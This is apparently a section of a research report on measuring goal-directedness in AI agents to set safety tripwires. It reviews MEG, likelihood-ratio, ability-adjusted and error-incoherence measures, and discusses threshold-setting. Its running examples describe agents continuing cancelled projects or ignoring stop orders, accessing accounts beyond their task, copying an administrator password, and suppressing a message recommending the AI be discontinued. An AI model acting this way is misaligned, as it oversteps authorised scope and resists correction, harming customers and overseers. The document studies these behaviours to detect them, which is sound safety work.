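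Testers need a record of the system's choices, a list of the actions it could have taken, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal. They then build a simulated agent that favours actions with higher expected utility but sometimes takes worse ones. For a single choice, the simulated agent takes action *d* in situation *s* with probability

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *d′*, *s*]),

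where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the utility to expect from that action and the sum runs over all the available actions *d′*. The number β sets how reliably the simulated agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the best action. The name "maximum entropy" comes from the fact that this is the most random agent that achieves a given average utility, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the skill.

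Testers adjust β until the simulated agent predicts the real one as well as it can. With *n* available actions, the score for a single choice is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where the average is over what the real system does. For a sequence of decisions, testers add up the same quantity across the sequence, and the expected utilities take later steps into account. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

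MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the most that a choice between two actions allows. A mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores only 0.19. The same calculation for 90% gives

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

So an agent that takes the favoured action nine times out of ten gets a little over half the maximum.

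Scores add up across decisions, so a hundred separate choices like this one would give about 37 nats out of a possible 69. A developer can therefore compare two releases only if both are tested in the same environment and on the same number of decisions. Otherwise a longer test could trigger the tripwire even if the newer release were no more goal-directed.

MEG also gives a system that reliably works against a goal as high a score as one that reliably works for it, because the goal predicts their actions equally well. Take the project-management agent from earlier, and treat the moment after cancellation as a choice between stopping and continuing, with higher utility for continuing. The old version, which continued in 2% of runs, scores 0.60 nats, while the new version, which continued in 11%, scores 0.35. The score falls even though the new version continues more often, because its behavior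 is less predictable. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative whenever the system does worse at the goal than random actions would, though their own experiments use the unsigned version. With that change, the agent's score rises from −0.60 to −0.35, as it should for a tripwire.

When testers don't know the goal, they can search through a set of possible utility functions and take the highest score that any of them achieves. They still have to decide which features of the world a utility function may depend on, such as files deleted, money spent or accounts opened. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, any perfectly predictable behaviour gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly that behaviour. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think little can be learned from scoring a language model with respect to the text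 it outputs. If testers leave out the feature that the system is steering, the score can be misleadingly low.

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent heads for a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They made the agent act at random in a growing share of its moves. With 10% random moves, its score with respect to the environment's official reward was 2.4 nats, and with 50% it was 0.2. When they let a small neural network search for whichever goal fitted best, the same agents scored 26.1 and 2.9. Both versions rank the more random agent lower, but the second gives scores more than ten times higher for the same behaviour. A developer would therefore need to fix the set of goals before a threshold of, say, 5 nats meant anything.

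In another experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal agent each time. The score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search for an unknown goal gave between 32 and 35 throughout, since the agent always went to the nearest part of the target. For the one-square goal, the search gave only 34.3, even though the official reward alone gives 37.8. The search gives only a lower bound, so a poor search underestimates how goal-directed a system is, which can cause a tripwire to miss it.

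One of their theorems could help testers detect long-term plans. If every effect of an agent's actions on a distant outcome passes through a nearer state of the world, the agent's goal-directedness score must be at least as high for the nearer state as for the distant outcome. Testers could therefore find evidence of a year-long plan in how the agent steers next week, without simulating the whole year. However, their description of next week would have to include every route to the distant outcome, which would make it very long for a real company's computer network.

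MEG has the best theoretical foundation of the measures considered here, and it doesn't strictly need a known goal. But MacDermott and colleagues ran it on a laptop in a tiny grid, and they warn that the computation may be intractable in large environments. MEG also requires running other policies (rules that determine how likely a system is to take each action in each situation) in the environment, so logs of an agent at work are not enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and then spend the rest of the test in different parts of the environment. For a frontier agent, the realistic option is to reduce a test to a handful of discrete choices, such as stopping or continuing. MEG then gives a developer little information beyond the raw percentage of runs in which the agent made each choice.

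### How unlikely the behaviour would be by accident

Xu and Rivera also avoid naming the goal. They compare different ways in which someone might have come up with the system's policy:

- Random policy. Pick an action for each situation at random.
- Random reward. Assign a random reward to every state or transition in the environment, then take a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that reward.
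- Sparse reward. Do the same, but give a meaningful reward to only a few states or transitions. A policy that does well here probably has to look further ahead, because most steps earn nothing.

The goal-directedness of a policy is then a likelihood ratio, for example

*G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. A random pick produces any particular one about once in a million tries. If random rewards lead to that policy four times in a million, its score is about 4.

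Nobody can work through all the reward functions in a larger environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of policies from two of the sources and have it give the probability *p* that a new policy came from the more goal-directed one. By Bayes' theorem,

*G*(π) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The score is 1 when the classifier gives even odds (*p* = 0.5) and 4 when *p* = 0.8. It becomes very sensitive as *p* approaches 1, rising from 19 at 0.95 to 99 at 0.99. A small classifier error could easily push a highly goal-directed system's score over a threshold or keep it under one.

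To test the idea, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small decision problems of this size, solved half of them and gave the other half random policies. The most informative feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores left their current state more often and tended to keep more other states within reach. That fits an earlier theoretical result that optimal policies tend to keep their options open, which is a mild form of seeking power. The method worked less well in environments with less structure, because the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies. The classifiers also couldn't reliably tell sparse-reward policies from other reward-based ones.

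A larger test used Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate their training examples, but Xu and Rivera call the results on other policies inconclusive. In the most worrying check, they altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's 500 choices so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same rating as the working ones, so a tripwire could not rely on this measure.

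For the language model Llama-2-7B, they replaced rewards with the error signal used in training. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of mathematics problems, and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each sequence, as a rough equivalent of sparse reward. A classifier based on the copies' internal activations then ranked copies trained on a different set of problems, placing the one-token copies highest, the ten-token copies next and the every-token copies last. It identified the every-token copies with better than 70% accuracy.

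So the classifier found something that carries over between datasets and reflects how a model was trained. It is an assumption that this also reflects how the model will behave. It isn't obvious why learning from one token of a mathematics solution should make a model more persistent, let alone more inclined to resist correction.

One idea in the paper still deserves further work. Xu and Rivera argue, loosely by their own account, that short-sighted policies will get low scores because many other policies would do equally well on the same reward. If that is right, the ratio would rise with the length of the system's horizon, and a long horizon is one of the conditions for harm. At present, using the ratio on a frontier agent would mean training many comparison models for each release, and the result would still need a supporting behavioural test.

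### How much of its ability the system uses

Both measures mix up tendency and capability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, not because it has no goal. A mouse that always heads for where it thinks the cheese is, but can't tell left from right, would have a MEG of zero. The opposite error matters more for a tripwire. A more competent release may score higher with no change in what it tends to do. The language-model agent in that paper was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals, but coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same. A developer who compares releases should therefore hold difficulty constant and remove distracting objects, or at least keep them the same.

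Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem by measuring ability separately and correcting for it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

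A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its abilities allow. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world. In one, the model must build the tallest possible tower using two of several blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each reading is off by around 10%. A careful model would measure every block many times before choosing.

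Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose also that a certain model, when measuring is its only job, judges heights well enough to reach 16.6 cm, but that in the full task its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is

(16.2 − 15) / (16.6 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

The model loses a quarter of the score because it did worse than it could have. The last 0.4 cm, which it cannot reach, does not lower the score.

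Everitt and colleagues use a simulation to estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities. They first have the model estimate one block's height as a separate task and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 rounds of the tower task with an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it judges tallest. They use the same method for harder tasks with more subtasks. In one, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it must also build the towers while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.

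The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, even with at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Long inputs can also make models perform worse, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the whole task, so input length was not the main problem.

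The scores didn't just reflect ability. GPT-4o was excellent at building a given configuration of towers but no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property. In a different kind of test, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can either give up or start again. The ranking on this test was similar, except for the Gemini models.

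Testers need to be careful with simple counts of persistence, because a stuck model can look like a very determined one. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and took the same measurement over and over. The wording of the prompt also matters. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, though neither effect was very large. A developer should keep the prompt's wording fixed, along with the threshold.

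Of the measures here, this one is the closest to ready for use. It needs only ordinary access to the model, and the original study took about 800 short runs per model. But it has three serious gaps as a trigger.

A measure of how fully a model uses its abilities has a ceiling, because a model that already uses all of them can't score any higher on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already close to a full score in early 2025. The increase that a tripwire is meant to catch may happen beyond that point, when an agent keeps pursuing the task in ways nobody wanted. Harder tasks would leave room for higher scores, but a full score would still mean that the model tried as hard as it could, which customers want it to do.

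The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because they kept making up the environment's responses. Most current agents are reasoning models. A developer would have to repeat the study with a better interface and more realistic tasks that still break down into subtasks.

Most importantly, Everitt and colleagues measured pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They note that measuring directedness towards goals the model brings with it would be valuable. Their formula would allow this in principle, since it works for any outcome testers can score. Suppose the outcome is gaining access to an account outside the task. The agent gets in on 40% of runs when instructed to, and on 2% of runs when given an ordinary task that doesn't need the account. If random actions never succeed, its score is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. If the next release gets in on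 60% of runs when instructed and 3% when not, its score is still 0.05, so greater skill can account for the whole increase in uninstructed access. If the uninstructed rate were 12% instead, the score would be 0.20, and greater skill could not account for that increase.

This adaptation seems promising but needs testing. Even if it works, developers should still monitor the unadjusted rate, because a break-in to an outsider's account does the same harm whether it is explained by the agent's skill or its inclination.

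### Whether the system keeps making the same mistake

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent way. This is the idea behind the measure of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which borrows a standard tool from statistics. They run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Summed over a set of questions, the share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

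error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, its mistakes are pure scatter.

For the project-management agent, error-incoherence could distinguish patterns of behaviour that a simple count cannot. Suppose testers run the agent many times on each of ten kinds of project, and it continues after cancellation in 10% of all runs. If it always continues in one kind of project and never in the other nine, the error is 0.1, all of it is bias, and error-incoherence is 0. If it continues one time in ten in every kind of project, the error is still 0.1, but bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09, and error-incoherence is 0.9. An investigator would want to know which pattern she is dealing with, because the first suggests that something about that kind of project reliably sets the behaviour off, while the second looks more like noise.

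Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. On all of these tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of a model's errors the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took.

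Longer reasoning might simply mean that the question is harder. To check, researchers split the attempts at each science question or programming problem into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was substantially more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more coherent, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the halves.

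The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

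They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex work, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, fairly few systems should trip a goal-directedness tripwire. But nearly all their tasks had a clear right answer and, in their judgement, a well-specified training objective. They worry that bias could dominate as models improve if the objective is poorly specified. The study is therefore least informative about goal misspecification, which tripwires are partly meant to catch.

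There is also a problem with using the number as a trigger. For a single yes-or-no behaviour with failure rate *f*, the error is *f*, bias² is *f*², and variance is *f*(1 − *f*). Error-incoherence is therefore just 1 − *f*. A model that improves from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and looks far less coherent, without any change in what it aims at. Hägele and colleagues describe the ratio as comparable across levels of capability. For pass-or-fail outcomes, that holds only if the comparison is between systems with similar failure rates. (Their finding about longer attempts survives this objection, since the two halves had similar scores.)

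Low error-incoherence doesn't imply a goal either. A model that never carries the one in long addition makes consistent errors, as does the script from earlier that fails every night because someone moved a folder. Bias is also defined only relative to a known target, so testers have to decide what the right behaviour would have been. That is easy when the model should have stopped after a cancellation, but much harder when the job is open-ended.

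The measure is feasible on a frontier agent, but repeating 400 simulated projects 30 times each would take 12,000 runs per release. Testers could save money by running each project once and repeating only a sample of them, with extra repeats for any that went wrong. They should also test the agent together with all the software around it, because a product that checks and retries its own work may be much more coherent than the model alone. In one experiment, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. However, an agent can't average over actions that it can't undo.

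### Whether the system's preferences fit together

The measures so far depend on what a system does, but it takes less work to ask the system what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) studies whether the choices language models make between pairs of outcomes fit a single utility function. The idea comes from older theorems in decision theory, which show that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising some utility function.

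A simple version of such a test looks for cycles. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three can match its answers. Random answers would form a cycle in 2 of the 8 possible patterns, so they would avoid one 75% of the time. A model that avoids cycles in 95% of triples is four-fifths of the way from random answers to perfect consistency.

This measure doesn't require knowing the model's goal in advance. It works on any model that can answer questions, and the test might take an afternoon. A strong preference that appears across unrelated questions might be a goal that nobody assigned, which is the kind of goal a tripwire should detect.

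The weakness of this measure is that a model can rank outcomes consistently when questioned and then ignore the ranking when it has a task to do. Consistent answers therefore don't establish that a goal drives behaviour, as Carlsmith requires. Training a model to answer questions about values in line with a written policy will probably also make it more consistent, which is hardly a reason to restrict it. Goal pursuit doesn't strictly require consistency either. Xu and Rivera note that sensible agents may have incomplete preferences, with no view on some comparisons. They also note that if utility may depend on the whole history of actions, it can trivially describe any behaviour, a problem MEG also has to avoid.

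Answers can also be unstable. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, its answer differed in nearly every sample. Forced choices between two options may well be more stable, but a tester can't tell without asking each question more than once.

Preference tests seem more useful for suggesting which goals to investigate than for triggering restrictions. If a model keeps ranking its own continued operation above its users' interests, testers can build scenarios to check whether it acts on that goal.

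### Matching the measures to the increase

A designer who wants to catch one of the four kinds of increase described earlier can draw on these measures to very different degrees.

| Kind of increase | Most useful measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence on an assigned task | Share of ability used, supplemented by attempts to start again after a setback | Room above a full score; versions for reasoning models and realistic work |
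| Action beyond the authorised scope | Rate of unauthorised actions, with and without an adjustment for ability | Any test of the adjusted score |
| The same unassigned goal across contexts | In theory, MEG with an unknown goal; preference tests to suggest candidates | A method that works on a frontier agent |
| Resistance to correction | Rate of continuing after a stop order, with error-incoherence to show whether it recurs in the same settings | Enough repeated runs; a way to tell refusal from misunderstanding |

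Only persistence has a measure that researchers designed for it and tried on several commercial models, but an increase in persistence matters least for safety. For scope and resistance, no published score is better than a simple count of how often the agent does something forbidden in scenarios built for the purpose. This count works on any agent, costs relatively little, and can be understood by an executive who doesn't know information theory. However, testers have to think of the forbidden behavior beforehand.

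That drawback is worst for an unassigned goal that appears across contexts, which no current method measures well. The methods that can search for an unknown goal work in grids and small decision problems, while those that work on commercial models need someone to supply the goal. For now, a developer can set firm thresholds on scope and resistance, treat the share of its ability that a model uses as background information, and test for particular unassigned goals, such as self-preservation, one at a time.

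## Checking that the measure tracks goal pursuit

If an agent continues after a stop order more often in one release than in the last, it may be pursuing goals more steadily. It may also just be better at the work, or the test may contain an object or phrase that triggers the behavior. Before the developer sets a threshold for how often the agent continues, she needs evidence that this rate tracks goal pursuit.

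### Separating pursuit from ability

A more able agent can score higher without trying any harder, so testers have to correct for ability. Suppose they give an agent a set of faulty programs to repair. It has to find each fault and then write a fix. When they test the two jobs separately, the current release finds 80% of the faults and fixes 75% of the faults that testers point out to it. If the two steps are independent, full use of both abilities would repair 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the programs. The agent repairs 45%. The next release finds 95% and fixes 90%, so full use would repair 85.5%, and it repairs 64%. Random edits repair nothing, so the share of ability that each release uses is

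current release: 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

next release: 0.64 / 0.855 ≈ 0.75.

The raw score has risen by 19 percentage points, but the adjusted score hasn't changed. A tripwire set at a raw score of 60% would have restricted the new release because it was better at programming.

This adjustment assumes that the agent tries hard on the subtasks when they are given separately. Everitt and colleagues, whose measure it follows, acknowledge assuming that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. If the current release was not trying hard on the subtasks either, it may have been as able as its successor. The whole rise from 45% to 64% would then have come from greater effort, and the adjusted score would not have shown it, because effort raised both the top and bottom of the fraction. Testers can reduce this risk by measuring the subtasks with the strongest elicitation they can manage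 (the prompts, tools and computing effort that bring out what a model can do).

The agent also has to understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort. In three of the four main tasks, Everitt and colleagues had to nudge the models to consider that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best one.

Another approach is to make the test so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) measured traits such as risk aversion with simple three-option questions. Two of the options appeal to opposite tendencies and the third is a poor choice for anyone, which exposes models that answer at random. A stop order has some of the same advantage, since any agent that can read the order can obey it, but continuing the task takes skill. An agent that crashes when its task disappears will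 appear to comply, and a later version may appear to resist the order only because the crash has been fixed.

### An agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how much work it takes to check even a simple case. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a marked square in grids written as text, with the whole grid visible. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

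The agent was always told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. A tester who used that share to measure goal-directedness would mistake the effect of walls for a drop in goal-directedness.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made the grids harder. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference on any of their measures. This is what one would expect if the agent was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout, though it doesn't prove that the changes had no effect.

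Objects that only looked like goals did affect the agent. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of attempts, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid with no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

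The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained what keys do and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door. Either way, the result should worry developers. If the useless object in a test were an administrator's password, and the agent copied it in 17% of runs, the testers might well report that the agent was acquiring access it didn't need. To check whether the agent copied the password for the access it gives, they would have to run the same test with an equally conspicuous object that gives no access to anything.

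The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The better type of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It reconstructed walls imprecisely, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions.

The researchers used these reconstructed maps to check whether wrong moves made sense given what the model seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

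The conclusion is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. The agent has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some mistakes would look correct by chance even on a badly wrong map. Over all moves, the agent also agreed with the reconstructed maps less often (82.5%) than with the real grids (about 87%). Agreement rose above the real-grid figure when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but a looser standard makes agreement easier even if the maps are wrong.

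Another set of probes predicted the agent's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The probes got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can detect information that the model isn't using, so the researchers also tried to change the agent's moves by replacing activations. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, while replacing them in every layer always did. The researchers regard the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open problem.

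This result comes from one fairly small model in a grid where nothing was hidden. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B and the more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked for no reason and walked towards known dead ends. The researchers dropped that version because they could not tell whether the models were unable to reach the goal or were not pursuing it. For now, probes seem more useful for investigating why a tripwire was triggered than for providing the number that triggers it.

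### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A goal has no single correct description. Behaviour that fits the goal of winning a tennis match may fit the goal of winning it within a certain time equally well, and every added condition gives another candidate.
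2. A behavioural score depends on the formal model that the tester chooses. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable, so testers simplify, and in doing so they rule out some goals in advance.
3. Looking inside the system doesn't settle the question. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse can be searching for cheese while being aware only that it wants something yellow.
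4. On Dennett's account, which the behavioural measures rely on, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the tester's model of it, not an underlying property of the system.

The point about descriptions is the strongest. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. One can say that its goal is to set the room to 20°, and nothing in its behaviour contradicts this. The example of the two mice is less persuasive, because a quantity can exist even if it is very hard to calculate.

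The evidence against looking inside is thin. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But they allow that the classifiers themselves may be at fault, and the maze researchers had more success with activations, which change with the situation the model is in. (Locating the goal in a model's activations still falls short of showing that the model pursues it.)

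Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, which specifies the system's boundary, how to tell whether the system causes its own actions, which goals count, and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. The objection may matter a good deal in philosophy, but a tripwire can work even if agency is relative to a frame. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures against the road. A measure of agency is good enough for a developer if two teams using the same frame get the same number, and that number predicts what the agent will do next month.

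Rajcic and Søgaard concede much of this. They are open to treating the measures as practical tools, as long as testers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

A developer doesn't have to show that an agent really has a goal, but she does have to distinguish between rival descriptions of the agent when they predict different behaviour in use. The project-management agent that continues after cancellation might be steering towards a finished project, or it might only be avoiding half-written files. Both would produce the same score in a test that cancels in the middle of an edit. If the testers cancel after the agent has saved everything, an agent that only avoids half-written files will stop, while one steering towards a finished project will continue. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere the agent will work, she doesn't need to choose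 between them.

The written rule should therefore name the goal. Another team can check whether a system "continues a cancelled project, in this simulator, when continuing would finish it," but it can't check a general goal-directedness score of 0.3.

### Whose score it is

The boundary is the easiest choice to forget in Abel and colleagues' list. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The software around a language model could likewise count as part of the system or part of its surroundings.

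Suppose a bare model keeps working on a project after cancellation in 3% of runs. The product built on it includes an ordinary scheduler that restarts any task without a completion note, and the product keeps working in 14% of runs. The scheduler has no meaningful goals, but in those runs the agent is still working on a project the customer cancelled.

A group of agents can behave differently from each of its members. For example, a planning agent might assign jobs to five workers, each of which stops when it receives a cancellation and so scores 0% when tested alone. If the planner reassigns unfinished jobs to workers that never received the cancellation, the group can still finish most of the cancelled projects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes an agentic system in terms of the interaction between people, agents and their environment, which allows a group like this one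 to have its own score.

The threshold should apply to whatever the company deploys, rather than to the bare model, because the deployed system is what the company will be restricting. If several copies of the model share work, the test should include several copies. Testers should also score the bare model to locate the source of an increase. In the example, comparing the 3% with the 14% suggests that the source is the scheduler, which an engineer could fix in an afternoon. A company that sells access to a model and leaves others to build the products has no single arrangement to test, so it would need to test a few standard ones.

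Whichever unit the company chooses, the rule has to specify its prompts, tools and number of copies, and the testers have to use the same unit for each release. Otherwise a score may rise only because they tested a model in January and a product in June. Everitt and colleagues tested models without a product's surrounding software, so their scores can't serve as a baseline for a product.

### Checks before setting a threshold

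Testers can first try the measure on systems whose level of goal pursuit they already know. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push twelve language models towards or away from each of four traits, in seven steps, and checked whether the measured trait changed to match. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation was 0.9 or higher. A few were much lower, including 0.12 for one model on introversion. It is hard to tell whether the measure failed in these cases or the model ignored the prompt.

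None of the four traits was goal-directedness, but the method also works for it. A developer could make one version of her agent more persistent by instructing it to finish no matter what, and another more able by giving it better tools. A good measure should rise clearly for the first version and barely for the second.

The score should also depend on whether the behaviour would serve the supposed goal. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 language models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. The researchers varied six strategic factors, such as whether the forbidden action would achieve anything, and six others, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text. In over 600,000 samples,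 the two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and the strategic factors did not matter more for more capable models. A raw rate of bad behaviour may therefore reflect the wording and setting of a test as much as anything like a goal.

For the project-management agent, testers could run every cancelled project in two versions, one in which continuing would still deliver the project and one in which it would achieve nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend comparing odds instead of percentages, since a rise from 1% to 5% means more than a rise from 50% to 54%. If the agent continues in 11% of runs when it would help and 3% when it wouldn't, the odds ratio is

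(0.11 / 0.89) / (0.03 / 0.97) ≈ 4.

If it continues in 11% of both, it is probably following a habit, which may still need fixing but is poor evidence of goal pursuit.

Testers can spoil this comparison when they build the scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no forbidden behaviour in their first versions and had to adjust the settings until some appeared. If testers adjust a scenario until one particular model misbehaves, almost any later change will tend to reduce the misbehaviour, because they picked an extreme case. A tripwire built around the January release could then give a lower reading in June even if the agent had become more goal-directed. The researchers guarded against this by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

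A measure should also predict behaviour in scenarios that were not used to design it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, first from labels for the abilities each question demands and then with trait labels added. On sets of questions the classifier had not seen, the trait labels improved its AUROC by 0.019 on average, a small improvement that appeared for ten of the twelve models. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5.) Like the ability labels, the trait labels describe the questions, so the result is better evidence that traits affect outcomes than that a model's own score predicts them. A tripwire needs evidence that the score is predictive, which means testing whether agents that score higher in the simulator overstep more often in a different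 simulator or in a supervised trial.

Developers don't yet have a ready-made measure that has passed all these checks. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released questions for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, including the need for power and the need for achievement, but not goal-directedness. To check the questions, the researchers had a language model judge what range of each trait a question calls for, without seeing the intended answer. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. As they point out, this tests the labels and doesn't estimate any AI system's propensity.

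The number of these checks a developer needs depends on what she wants to claim. A raw count of break-ins only has to be reliable, since she wants to prevent break-ins whatever their cause. Before she uses an adjusted score or claims that several behaviours reflect one goal, the measure should pass every check.

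## Setting the threshold

The company in the running example decided in January that its agent could continue working on up to 8% of cancelled projects before restrictions applied. It could as easily have chosen 4% or 15%. A developer can set this threshold by picking an absolute level, by limiting the rise over an earlier model, or by working backwards from a risk she is willing to accept.

### Levels, rises and acceptable risks

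An absolute level is easy to state and check. Its main weakness is that the number applies to only one particular test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on the scoring rule, elicitation method, threat model and sampling as well as on the model. If the testers write harder projects or a stricter scoring rule in March, 8% becomes a different threshold. They would have to run the old version of the model on the new test and adjust the number to match.

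If a threshold limits how much goal-directedness can rise over an earlier model, developers don't have to decide which level is dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body, describes developers who decide in advance that a certain increase in performance, or a certain period of time, will trigger fuller testing, however far from danger the model seems. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI systems that automate AI research. They would measure progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. They chose this approach because automated research has no single path to harm that they could model, and the same is largely true of goal-directedness.

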